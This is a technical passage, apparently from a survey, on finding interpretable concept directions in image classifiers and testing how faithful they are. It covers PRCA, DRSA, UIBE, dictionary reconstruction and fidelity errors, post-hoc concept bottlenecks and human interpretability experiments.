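In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) measure relevance by starting with an attribution method, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), that divides a class score among a layer's neurons. They then calculate how much of that relevance would belong to a new set of directions.

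To find out, they insert a "virtual layer" that multiplies the activation a by an orthogonal matrix Uᵀ and then by U, which undoes the first step and so leaves the prediction as it was. Chormai and colleagues group the columns of U into blocks U₁, …, U_K. Each block spans a subspace, which may have one dimension or many, and

a = U₁U₁ᵀa + … + U_KU_Kᵀa.

Suppose the attribution method gives neuron j the relevance Rⱼ. The simplest LRP rule divides Rⱼ among the subspaces in proportion to what each contributes to aⱼ. Write cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ for the relevance per unit of activation, with cⱼ = 0 for inactive neurons, and call the whole vector c the context vector. Adding up the shares over all neurons gives subspace k the relevance

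Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc).

A subspace is relevant only if the activation has a large component in it and the classifier responds to that component. The relevances of all the subspaces add up to the total relevance of the neurons, so the change of coordinates preserves the total.

### Principal relevant components

The next step is to choose U. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the subspace with the highest average relevance over the images of a class. For a single direction u of length one, the average is

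E[(u·a)(u·c)] = uᵀE[acᵀ]u = ½ uᵀΣu, where Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ].

The last step holds because uᵀAu = uᵀAᵀu for any square matrix A. A unit vector u that maximises uᵀΣu must satisfy Σu = λu, so it is an eigenvector of Σ, and its average relevance is λ/2. The best single direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the best d-dimensional subspace is spanned by the top d eigenvectors.

Replacing c with a turns Σ into 2E[aaᵀ], and the solution is then PCA on uncentred data. Unlike PCA, PRCA also requires the classifier to respond positively along the chosen direction.

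In the fur-and-wheel layer, the car score is −a₁ + 2a₂, so every image has the context vector (−1,2). For images with one wheel and no fur, a = (1,2), and Σ has rows (−2,0) and (0,8). PRCA therefore selects (0,1), the second neuron, instead of the wheel direction (1,2), even though these images contain a single concept and the score is linear. The wheel direction has a relevance of 3, the whole car score. The second neuron has a relevance of 4 because it excludes the first neuron's contribution of −1, which is evidence against a car.

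PCA would find the wheel direction exactly on these images, but as more fur appears in them, its first direction turns towards fur by as much as 37 degrees. PRCA's direction turns only half as far because it lies midway between the average activation and the context vector.

Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA by making heatmaps from only the relevance that passes through one direction. They removed patches from each image, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the class-score curve. A smaller area means the score fell faster, so the heatmap was better at locating the evidence. On VGG16 with LRP, the area was 5.36 for PRCA, 7.67 for the most relevant neuron, 7.92 for PCA and 9.28 for a random direction. The full layer gave 5.97, so keeping only the PRCA direction improved the heatmap. They attribute this to counter-evidence that hides mildly relevant features in ordinary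 heatmaps, much as the −1 on the first neuron reduces the car score.

### Dividing the evidence among several subspaces

One direction per class cannot show that a classifier recognises basketball from several different cues. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into K subspaces and aims to give each its own share of the evidence. It keeps only positive relevance and combines the values in two stages.

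Within each subspace, the objective takes the square root of the average squared relevance over images. Relevances of 4 and 0 on two images then give 2.8, while 2 and 2 give only 2, which favours subspaces that matter a lot for some images. Across subspaces, the objective averages the square roots and squares the result. Totals of 4 and 4 then give 4, while 8 and 0 give only 2, which keeps any one subspace from taking all the relevance. The problem has no closed-form solution, so Chormai and colleagues start from a random orthogonal matrix and alternate small improvements with steps that make the matrix orthogonal again.

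In VGG16, four subspaces for the class "basketball" corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. ACE had also found the jerseys, but in a different classifier.

To compare DRSA with other ways of dividing a layer, Chormai and colleagues removed the top patches for all four subspaces in parallel. Lower figures are again better.

| Four subspaces | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet, LRP | ResNet-18, LRP |
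|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| From labelled concepts | 3.36 | 3.30 | – | 2.57 |
| DRSA with a in place of c | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

The labelled concepts are neurons from Network Dissection for VGG16 and directions from Interpretable Basis Decomposition for ResNet-18. DRSA has the lowest figure in every column. The most relevant comparison is with the third row, which shows the same method without information about the classifier's response. Adding that information clearly helped on VGG16 with LRP, helped by less than the largest error bar in two other columns, and did not help on NFNet, the most accurate of the three networks on ImageNet. Most of the improvement over random subspaces came from structure in the activations alone.

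The test also favours subspaces that highlight different places in the image, so separating two concepts that occupy the same place, such as the colour and pattern of a wing, would do little to improve the result.

### From sparse detectors to influential ones

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas introduced unsupervised interpretable basis extraction (UIBE) in 2023 as a method that makes no use of class scores. It looks for a rotation of the layer in which each axis is the weight vector of a concept detector,

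yᵢ = σ(sᵢ(wᵢ·a − bᵢ)),

where σ is the same function as in Net2Vec and sᵢ sets how sharply the detector switches on. The idea is that a patch of an image usually shows one or a few concepts out of many, so few detectors should be on at once. UIBE divides each yᵢ by their sum to get proportions qᵢ and minimises the entropy −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. If two detectors are fully on and the others off, the entropy is 1, and if one is on it is 0.

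The entropy is also 0 if only one detector responds and its value is 0.1, because its proportion is still 1. UIBE therefore adds −Σ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ, which is 3.3 in that case and 0 when the detector is fully on. Two other terms make every detector respond to a minimum share of patches and keep a wide margin around its boundary. Unlike an SAE, UIBE doesn't rebuild the activations.

*Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) added a term that does use the classifier. Suppose the detectors for trees and benches are on in a photograph of a park. The method moves each activation backwards along the weights of those detectors until both are off. If trees and benches were the evidence for "park", the classifier's prediction should become uncertain, so the new term rewards high entropy in its class probabilities.

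The main measure of interpretability adds up the best overlap with human labels for each distinct concept found. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise actions, the score was 16.2 for neurons, 18.5 for UIBE and 26.9 with the new term. The gain was smaller on a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, from 28.4 to 31.5. On VGG16, all three sets of units scored about 12.

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) dropped the method's requirement that the detectors be perpendicular and paired each detector with an encoding direction, like Pahde and colleagues' pattern. They compute this direction with the same formula as Pahde and colleagues, but replace the human label with the detector's output wᵢ·a and use only patches where the detector is on. Including the other patches would bias the estimate, because concepts such as "car"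 and "tree" tend to exclude each other.

The 2025 method also changes the condition for an uncertain prediction. The 2024 method only switches off concepts that are present, but a concept's confident absence is evidence too. The 2025 method therefore moves every activation to a point where all the detectors' outputs are uncertain, and requires the classifier's prediction to be uncertain there as well. In the fur-and-wheel layer, with both thresholds at 0.5, this point is (1.5, 1.5), where the car score is 1.5, halfway between the scores for one unit of fur and one of wheel.

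On ResNet-18 with 512 directions, the new detectors matched human labels better than neurons or PCA did. Precision averaged 0.82 for the best variant, 0.69 for neurons and 0.25 for PCA. Recall was only about 0.2 for both the new detectors and neurons, so each detector missed most examples of its concept. Average precision, which unlike precision doesn't depend on each method's threshold, gave the same order: 0.51, 0.43 and 0.16. On VGG16, the new detectors did no better than NMF on these measures.

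Directions chosen with the classifier's help scored no higher than neurons for average influence on its predictions on four of the five networks. On ResNet-18, for example, the better variant scored 0.63, compared with 0.69 for neurons and 0.74 for PCA. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that less interpretable directions mix several concepts and so affect many classes, while a clear concept affects only a few. This is plausible because the measure averages over all classes, and a direction for wheels should have no effect on most of them.

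A more favourable result comes from counting the directions that have a statistically significant effect on at least one class, with and without the term that aligns the detectors with the classifier. In the variant that moves activations only along the concepts' own directions, adding the term raised the count from 93 to 673 out of 1,120 on EfficientNet, but only from 291 to 304 out of 448 on ResNet-18.

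### Correcting a classifier's mistakes

Making relevant directions easier to find should help to remove shortcuts. VGG16 relies partly on watermarks with Chinese characters to recognise the class "carton". One of the four DRSA subspaces for this class captured the watermark, although a person had to inspect the subspaces to identify which one. Chormai and colleagues put watermarks on a quarter of the test images from similar classes, which lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the subspace's above-average relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 points, but those images have to be made first.

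In a smaller experiment in 2025, Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a network to tell bishops, knights and rooks apart, with the word "rook" printed on half of the rooks in the training set. The network reached 93 per cent accuracy on clean test images but only 34 per cent when every image had the word, because it classified every image as a rook. One of six learned detectors responded to the word, and its encoding direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction they computed from labels. Subtracting this encoding direction wherever the detector was active raised accuracy on images with the word to 65 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean images by one point. Subtracting the detector's own weights instead did not help, nor did subtracting nine of the ten random directions they tried.

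The advantage of the encoding direction agrees with what Pahde and colleagues found, but the experiment is weak evidence for using the classifier's decisions. The dataset had only 210 images, and the layer had only 16 channels. The researchers who ran the experiment also knew what they were looking for, and they call the number of detectors the most important setting to tune. They did not report whether the same method without the alignment term would have found the watermark, which was in the same corner of every marked image.

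### Relevance depends on how it is measured

PRCA and DRSA start from the relevance of neurons, and different attribution methods divide a score differently. On VGG16 with LRP, PRCA's area was 2.56 lower than PCA's (lower is better). When Chormai and colleagues repeated the test with Shapley values, the area was 5.75 for PRCA and 6.07 for PCA, a difference about the size of the largest error bar. The full layer, at 5.30, now did better than PRCA. The results with Shapley values therefore give little reason to prefer PRCA to PCA.

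Even these two versions are not fully independent. Shapley values don't produce the formula that PRCA needs, so Chormai and colleagues compute them for the neurons and then use the LRP rule to pass them on to the new directions. They acknowledge that the difficulties of attribution also affect their methods.

One of these difficulties is that tiny changes to an image can make its heatmap look like that of a different picture while the prediction stays the same. PRCA offers some protection against this. For photographs of Tibetan terriers altered in this way, the part of the heatmap that passed through the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original than to the false target. PRCA averages over 500 unaltered images, so an attack on one image cannot move the direction. This does not help if the attribution method is wrong about the whole class.

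Completeness and the entropy terms avoid attribution, but completeness depends on the choice of φ, and the 2025 method assumes that a classifier is uncertain when the concepts are ambiguous. A picture that clearly shows both a cat and a car may also produce an uncertain prediction.

### Concepts or class detectors

At the last layer, the directions that most affect the class scores are the classes' weight vectors. Using one detector per class would give a completeness of about 1 but explain nothing, because attributing a zebra prediction to an active zebra detector only repeats the prediction. Any method that rewards influence on the output tends towards this solution.

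Yeh and colleagues learn one set of concepts for all classes, and classes share many of them. A grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large dark eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Their coherence terms probably encourage this sharing, since the terms apply to patches rather than to whole animals. After removing near-duplicates, they still had 53 concepts for 50 classes, so the size of the set did little to force sharing.

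Chormai and colleagues found less sharing when they used DRSA on six kinds of butterfly. Six of the eight subspaces each belonged to a single species. The other two captured yellow surfaces, shared by ringlets and sulphurs, and white dots, shared by monarchs and admirals. They chose an early stage of the network for this analysis, where one would expect general patterns to be more common than near the output.

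The 2024 experiments show most clearly how the classification term shifts directions towards the network's output classes. In the ResNet-50 trained on actions, the term raised the number of action detectors from 140 to 1,082, more than half of the directions, while texture detectors fell from 665 to 37. The 1,082 action detectors covered only 120 actions, an average of nine detectors each. In the scene classifier, scene detectors rose from 117 to 258 and object detectors fell from 248 to 174. Doumanoglou and colleagues regard this as a success because the new units suit the network's task. But a "stove" detector tells a person more about why the network classified a picture as a kitchen than a "kitchen" detector does.

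The 2025 method avoids the worst of this. With 512 directions on a scene classifier, one variant matched 66 different objects and 165 scenes, compared with 43 and 135 for the neurons. The classifier's decisions seem to account for only part of the improvement. With 448 directions, the measure of distinct concepts was 32.1 with the alignment term and 29.0 without it, both far above the 18.7 for all 512 neurons.

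## Do the new units keep the information the classifier uses?

A dictionary that allows only non-negative codes, or only a few active units, usually loses part of each activation. This loss matters for explaining a classifier only if it changes the classifier's output. Because a small loss can change more predictions than a large one, researchers have to measure the error in the activations and the change in predictions separately.

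### Three errors and how they are related

Kůr and colleagues define three errors for a dictionary with an encoder E and a decoder D:

- The reconstruction error (RE) is the distance between the original activation a and the rebuilt activation D(E(a)).
- The fidelity error (FE) is the distance between the original output g(a) and g(D(E(a))), the output for the rebuilt activation.
- The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest distance from g(a) that any function of the codes E(a) can achieve.

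Each is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared distance over images. The completeness error is more lenient than Yeh and colleagues' completeness score because it allows any function of the codes, while their score passes the concepts back through the classifier's later layers.

The three errors always stand in the same order:

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE.

The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the codes and then applying g is one function of the codes, and the best such function does at least as well.

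The right-hand inequality needs an assumption about g, that it never stretches a distance by more than some factor L:

‖g(a) − g(a′)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − a′‖ for all activations a and a′.

L is called the Lipschitz constant of g. Substituting the rebuilt activation for a′ bounds the change in output for one image. Squaring both sides, averaging over images and taking the square root gives FE ≤ L · RE. If g computes a single score as a weighted sum, L is the length of the weight vector. For a linear layer with many outputs, L is the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any vector. For a deeper g, multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid L, but it is often far larger than necessary.

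In the fur-and-wheel layer, fur adds (2,1) to the activation and wheel adds (1,2). If the next layer computes a "cat" score as a₁ − 0.5a₂, the wheel terms cancel and the score is 1.5 times the amount of fur. Half of the images have 2 of fur, the rest have none, and wheels vary independently. Without the fur unit, the rebuilt activation lacks (4,2) on the furry images. The squared length of (4,2) is 20, so RE = √(20/2) = 3.16. L is the length of (1,−0.5), or 1.12, so L · RE = 3.54. The cat score falls from 3 to 0 on the furry images, so FE = √(9/2) = 2.12. The wheel unit carries no information about fur, so the best guess of the cat score from it is always 1.5, and MCE = 1.5. In this example, MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE becomes 1.5 ≤ 2.12 ≤ 3.54.

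### Why reconstruction error cannot rank dictionaries

The activation (7,5) is 3 times the fur unit plus 1 times the wheel unit, and its cat score is 4.5. Dropping the wheel unit leaves (6,3). The reconstruction error is the length of the missing part (1,2), √5 ≈ 2.24, but the cat score is still 4.5. Dropping the fur unit instead leaves (1,2), and the score falls to 0.

In that image, dropping fur also removes more of the activation than dropping wheel does. But an image with 1 of fur and 3 of wheel has the activation (5,7) and a cat score of 1.5. Dropping fur from it changes the activation by only √5 but lowers the score to 0, while dropping wheel changes the activation by three times as much and leaves the score at 1.5.

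A low reconstruction error and a moderate L therefore guarantee a low fidelity error, but a dictionary can also have a low fidelity error when its reconstruction error is high. The bound covers the worst case, where the whole error points in the direction to which g is most sensitive. An error of (2,−1) has length √5 and changes the cat score by 2.5, exactly L · √5. An error of (1,2) has the same length but does not change the score. R² depends only on the squared length of the errors, so both errors lower it equally, and a dictionary with an R² of 0.9 may damage the predictions more than one with 0.7.

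Kůr and colleagues fitted five kinds of dictionary, each with 5, 25 or 50 concepts, to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet: PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of L · RE, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the class scores. One stage earlier, where the layer still has a grid of 49 positions, the fidelity error was about a tenth of L · RE, because errors at different positions partly cancel when the network averages over the grid before computing the scores.

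These ratios barely differed between methods, ranging only from 0.25 to 0.27 before the final layer, so a dictionary with a clearly lower reconstruction error also had a lower fidelity error. This makes R² more useful when it is the only measure available. But 50 concepts is very few for 1,000 classes, and an average over all the class scores can hide a large change in the score that decides a prediction.

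Results for single classes are less reassuring. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced the activations with reconstructions, and classified the images again. With reconstructions built from the atoms of CRAFT, which uses ordinary NMF, accuracy on the class "train" fell from 100 to 40 per cent.

Their own method, FACE, adds a second term to the NMF objective:

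½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q).

The rows of U are codes and the columns of W are atoms. The class probabilities are p for the original activations and q for the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when p and q agree and grows as they part. It also limits how far the probabilities can move, since a result known as Pinsker's inequality guarantees that

Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ √(2 · KL).

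With a divergence of 0.02, for example, the changes in all the class probabilities together add up to at most 0.2.

FACE kept 100 per cent accuracy on every class in the same test. It is trained to preserve predictions, so it should do well here, and the result isn't evidence that the atoms are meaningful. But the extra term does seem to change the explanation. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important atom was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body.

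For a fixed classifier, the scores can change by at most L · RE, so Bhusal and colleagues go too far when they argue that a low reconstruction error "offers no control over predictions". But this bound is loose if L is large, and when two classes are nearly tied, even a tiny change in the scores can swap them.

### When contributions add up to the score

People often want an explanation to divide a score among concepts. In the cat example, fur contributes 4.5 and the wheel contributes nothing. Such a division is exact if the decoder and g are both linear, apart from added constants. The score of the rebuilt activation is then

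b + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ,

where vᵢ is the amount of concept i in the code, b is a constant, and cᵢ is the dot product of the class's weights with atom i. For fur, cᵢ is (1,−0.5)·(2,1) = 1.5. The encoder can be as non-linear as it likes, so this covers sparse autoencoders as well as ICE and CRAFT, as long as only linear steps follow the chosen layer.

Kůr and colleagues compare three ways to compute a concept's contribution. Insertion adds one concept to an empty code and records the change in the score. Occlusion removes the concept from the full code. Gradient-times-input multiplies the amount of the concept by the rate at which the score changes with it. In the linear case, all three give cᵢvᵢ.

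The contributions add up to the score of the rebuilt activation, which can differ from the original score the classifier gave. The gap between the two scores is the fidelity error. In the ResNet-50 tests with linear decoders, the contributions summed to the rebuilt score to within rounding, but the rebuilt score of the predicted class typically differed from the original by about 6.

If g or the decoder is not linear, the contributions may not add up to the rebuilt score. Suppose a class score is fur multiplied by wheel, so that it rises only when both are present. If fur is 3 and wheel is 1, the score is 3. Insertion gives each concept a contribution of 0, because the score stays at 0 when only one is present. Occlusion gives each a contribution of 3, because removing either takes the score to 0. The contributions therefore total 0 under insertion and 6 under occlusion, instead of 3.

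Kůr and colleagues prove that the error in the total is at most the fidelity error plus

M · √(average of ‖v‖⁴),

where M is the fastest rate at which the gradient of the score changes as the code changes. In the product example, M is 1 and ‖v‖² is 3² + 1² = 10, so the second term is 10, compared with an actual error of 3. On real activations this guarantee is too loose to be useful. With the non-linear decoder on ResNet-50, the bound was between about 1,700 and 2,700, but the contributions never missed the rebuilt score by more than about 4.5 on average. Gradient-times-input came within 0.25. The exact results also apply only to class scores, because the softmax function that converts scores into probabilities isn't linear.

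### Importance, insertion and deletion

A unit can help rebuild an activation but be irrelevant to the prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photo of a St Bernard on a lawn. An atom for grass may be essential to describe the activation, but the classifier could recognise the dog without it. They therefore treat finding concepts and scoring their importance as separate steps.

Fel and colleagues' 2023 framework treats importance scores as the result of applying attribution methods, the techniques behind heatmaps, to codes instead of pixels. ACE and ICE use the gradient of the class score. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which it computes by randomly rescaling the codes and measuring how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for, alone or in combination with others. Fel and colleagues adapted seven more attribution methods.

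At the penultimate layer, where g is linear, most of these scores reduce to one of two formulas. The plain gradient gives cᵢ, which measures how strongly the class score responds to the concept and is the same for every image. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (a method based on random masks) all rank concepts by cᵢvᵢ, which also depends on how much of the concept the image contains. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies, gives every concept an importance of zero because the gradient of a linear function is constant.

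Fel and colleagues judge a ranking of concepts with deletion and insertion tests. Deletion sets the code of the most important concept to zero, then the next, and records the class score each time. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. Bhusal and colleagues instead use the area over the accuracy curve, so higher is better in their results. Insertion starts from an empty code and adds concepts back. Another test, μFidelity, removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the score with each group's total importance.

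Suppose three concepts contribute 5, 3 and 1 to a score of 9. Deleting them in that order gives scores of 9, 4, 1 and 0, while the opposite order gives 9, 8, 5 and 0. Since each deletion lowers the score by a fixed amount, deleting the largest contribution first always lowers it fastest. Fel and colleagues prove that gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are all optimal at the penultimate layer for this reason, and that each method has a μFidelity of exactly 1 there.

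The proof also shows that the tests don't measure what the dictionary lost in reconstruction. They start from the rebuilt activation and measure whether the importance scores match the effects of its parts. The proof doesn't depend on where the atoms came from, so random atoms would also have a μFidelity of 1.

### Are edited activations realistic?

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) reject deletion tests altogether, arguing in part that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting a code to zero may leave some of the concept behind or disturb others. Feature splitting makes this likely. In Sharma's aircraft classifier, for example, landing gear had several units, so zeroing one would not delete the concept.

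Their other reason is that the edited activation may be unlike any that a real image produces. If every photograph of a dog has at least some fur, the network has never processed an activation with all the other features of a dog but no fur. A non-linear g can behave unpredictably on such an activation, so its output may be poor evidence of how it treats real photographs.

Reconstruction can produce unrealistic activations even when no units are deleted. Fel and colleagues measured the distance from reconstructed activations to the nearest real ones. On ResNet-50, the distance was 0.36 for PCA and 0.29 for both NMF and k-means, although PCA had the lowest reconstruction error of the three. PCA's negative values may partly explain its greater distance. k-means stays close to real activations but reduces the whole dataset to a few points.

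The objection is most serious for early and middle layers, because much of the network comes after them. At the penultimate layer, the class scores are a linear function of the activations, so deleting a concept just subtracts a known amount from each score. Deletion results are easier to trust there, though they are little more than arithmetic.

Kumar and Ahuja propose a different test, called SURF. It predicts every class score by multiplying the amount of each concept by its stated importance and adding the results, then compares these predictions with the classifier's real scores. They argue that a person reading an explanation can do little more than this in their head. The tests introduced with ICE and with Yeh and colleagues' method instead rebuild the full activation and run the rest of the network on it, and neither uses the importance scores. When Kumar and Ahuja replaced more and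 more of an explanation with random content, only SURF showed the expected decline in faithfulness. Several methods whose concepts look convincing also scored poorly on SURF.

SURF requires an explanation to preserve information and to be simple enough that its parts can be added up. But an explanation that used each class's own weight vector as that class's only concept would still score well on SURF, as it would on the completeness score.

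### Why completeness cannot certify a concept set

Random concepts do well on older tests because, in a layer with d neurons, any d independent directions determine the activation and therefore the output. Directions drawn at random are almost certain to be independent, so d of them give a completeness error of zero. The reconstruction and fidelity errors are also zero if the decoder inverts the encoder. Similarly, Bau and colleagues' rotated AlexNet made the same predictions as the original with far fewer recognisable units.

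Far fewer than d directions are often enough. Suppose the images show only fur, so that every activation is a multiple of (2,1). When the amount of fur is 3, the activation is (6,3), and a meaningless direction with weights (0.3, −0.4) gives 0.6. Multiplying by 7.5 gives 4.5, the correct cat score, and the same multiplier works for any amount of fur.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove the general version. Suppose the activations fill only an m-dimensional flat part of the layer, so that a = Uz for some list z of m numbers. A matrix P of at least m random directions gives the scores c = Pa = PUz. Since PU is almost certainly invertible on these m numbers,

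a = U(PU)⁺c,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, the matrix that undoes PU. The recovery is a single matrix multiplication, so even a linear layer can learn it. If the activations lie on a curved surface instead, a result from geometry suggests that the number of random directions has to grow in proportion to m, but only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

Completeness can also mislead because a newly fitted function can use information the original classifier ignored. Suppose every image shows either 2 of fur or 2 of wheel, never both, and we keep only the wheel unit. The cat score depends only on fur, but a new function can compute it correctly on every image as 3 − 1.5·wheel, so the completeness error is 0. Someone who relied on that figure would conclude that wheels fully explain the cat score, although the classifier ignores wheels when computing it. Fidelity is measured by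 using the classifier's own later layers to compute the score from the rebuilt activation, so its error of 2.12 reveals the problem.

In Kůr and colleagues' tests, fitting a new function lowered the fidelity error by at most about 9 per cent, so the classifier's own layers were close to the best function the researchers could find. The choice between the two errors therefore made little difference there, though it matters a great deal in models that depend on a new classifier.

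### Post-hoc concept bottlenecks

A post-hoc concept bottleneck freezes a trained network, converts its activations into scores for named concepts, and trains a new classifier on those scores. The user can then see which concepts led to a prediction. Developers usually report that accuracy stays close to the original network's, but this alone may not show that the concepts work.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared these models with bottlenecks made of random directions. They tested a ResNet-18 on photographs of 200 bird species, and CLIP's image encoder on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As they added random directions, accuracy rose towards that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Named concepts gave only marginally better accuracy than the same number of random directions. Losch and colleagues had earlier found that, for street scenes, irrelevant concepts did almost as well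 as relevant ones once there were enough of them.

Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of shapes that vary in colour and texture to test whether the named concepts were correct. In these images, a known rule determines the class from the concepts, so a red, striped square belongs to the class "red striped square". They could therefore replace the fitted classifier with this rule, which works only if each concept score measures the concept it is named after.

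| Training of the concept detectors | Concept accuracy | Fitted classifier | Known rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The fitted classifier was almost perfect in every case, including the one where the rule did little better than guessing, which would give about 3 per cent. Accuracy on the final task therefore did not show that the names were wrong. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, seldom detected these concepts, and its 85 per cent probably reflects how often a concept is absent.

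Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the abstract patterns produce different activations from striped and coloured shapes, although both show stripes and colours. The detectors were right on 98 per cent of the patterns but only 77 per cent of the shapes. A researcher can predict such a drop without concept labels for the new task by training a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The more easily it does so, the less likely the detectors are to transfer well. This measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the loss of accuracy on the shapes, and above 0.85 when the detectors were moved between bird photographs and Broden.

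The other cause is systematic mistakes in automatic labels. The last row of the table shows that random mistakes do little harm, because they cancel out during training. But a model that outputs "boat" whenever an image contains water makes mistakes that depend on the image, and the detector learns them. The harm depends on the average product of the label error and each neuron's activation, which is close to zero for random mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using the correlation between errors and activations to choose a labelling model. This seems risky, since Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation on the shapes, 0.142, yet its labels led to the worst result in the table.

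There is no known rule for assigning ImageNet classes, so the test with artificial shapes has no direct equivalent for most photographs. The closest substitute is to compare the concept scores with human labels on images from the task itself.

### How much can ten concepts do?

Enough random directions can preserve information, so a stricter test limits the number of units. If a few units can reproduce a prediction, they must concentrate the relevant information in a way random directions do not.

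Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, ran such a test with a sparse autoencoder trained on three vision models at once: ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which learned to match images with text. A fixed random projection gives the activations of all three models the same size, 768 dimensions. The autoencoder has 6,144 units, with at most 32 active at each position, and a learned gate divides them between a dictionary shared by all three models and a separate dictionary for each model.

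For each of the three models, Zhu and Luo trained a new linear layer to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the projected features, averaged over positions. They then froze this layer, which was not part of the original model, and used it as the classifier in the test. They replaced the projected features with the reconstructed features, ranked the units by how much each contributed to the score of the correct class, and either kept or removed the top ten.

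Keeping only ten shared concepts gave the same prediction as the full dictionary for 62 to 88 per cent of images, depending on the vision model. Removing those ten left the prediction unchanged for 26 to 48 per cent. A dictionary of random perpendicular atoms did worse on both tests, measured by the change in the correct class's score. This comparison matters because choosing units for their contribution to a score will raise that score with almost any dictionary.

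These figures compare the ten concepts with the reconstruction rather than the original features, and the reconstruction had an R² of only about 0.60. If the reconstruction changed a prediction, the ten concepts could match the changed prediction and still count as a success. The test shows that the dictionary concentrates the evidence this linear layer uses from the reconstruction into a few concepts. It doesn't show how much evidence the reconstruction lost, or which features a network trained end to end as a classifier would use.

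Removing the ten units that had contributed most to the correct class left between a quarter and a half of the predictions unchanged. This also suggests that ten units rarely hold all the evidence for a prediction, since for many images the remaining units were enough to reach the same answer.

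## Are the new units easier to recognise than neurons?

It is hard to test whether people find learned units easier to understand than neurons. Asking which explanation they prefer only measures their satisfaction. A better test is to give them a task with a right answer, such as predicting which of two new images will activate a unit.

### Predicting which image activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) devised a task that tests how well people can recognise what activates a channel. The participant sees nine photographs that strongly activate the channel on one side of the screen and nine that hardly activate it on the other. Between them are two new photographs, and the participant has to pick the one that also activates the channel strongly. Someone who guessed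 would be right half the time.

Participants were right in 92 per cent of trials for channels of InceptionV1, but accuracy fell to 82 per cent when the reference images were synthetic pictures optimised to activate the channel. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on channels that the researchers had picked for looking interpretable than on random ones, and the difference was not significant.

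An accuracy of 92 per cent may leave learned directions more room for improvement than it appears to, because Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by taking the new photographs from the extremes of each channel's range. The task also does little to penalise polysemantic neurons. Suppose the nine strongly activating photographs for a neuron show five cat faces and four car fronts. If one of the new photographs shows a car, the participant can match it to the four car fronts without finding anything that cats and cars have in common.

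Zimmermann and colleagues extended the task to nine networks in 2023, testing 80 units from each. Participants were right in 83 per cent of trials for ResNet-50. The more capable networks were not generally easier to interpret. All the units were neurons, so the study gives a baseline for learned directions but does not test them.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments cost about 12,000 dollars. Klindt and colleagues, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, automated the task so they could also apply it to directions that don't align with single neurons. Their program measures how similar two images look by comparing the activations they produce in a separate, pretrained network. It then picks whichever of the two new images is closest to any of the nine reference images.

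Klindt and colleagues checked the program against the choices of Zimmermann and colleagues' participants. It predicted these choices moderately well for the early layers of ResNet-50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did not work well for later layers, so Klindt and colleagues studied an early layer, with 256 neurons, in a ResNet-50 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10.

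The program often got nearly every trial right, which made it hard to compare units, so the researchers used an interpretability index as their main measure. The index is the average similarity among the five images that activate a unit most. Directions from k-means clustering had a higher average index than the neurons, and also beat PCA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder. They kept their advantage in the two-choice task when the images came from the middle of a unit's activation range. This advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour and smallest when it compared them by class label.

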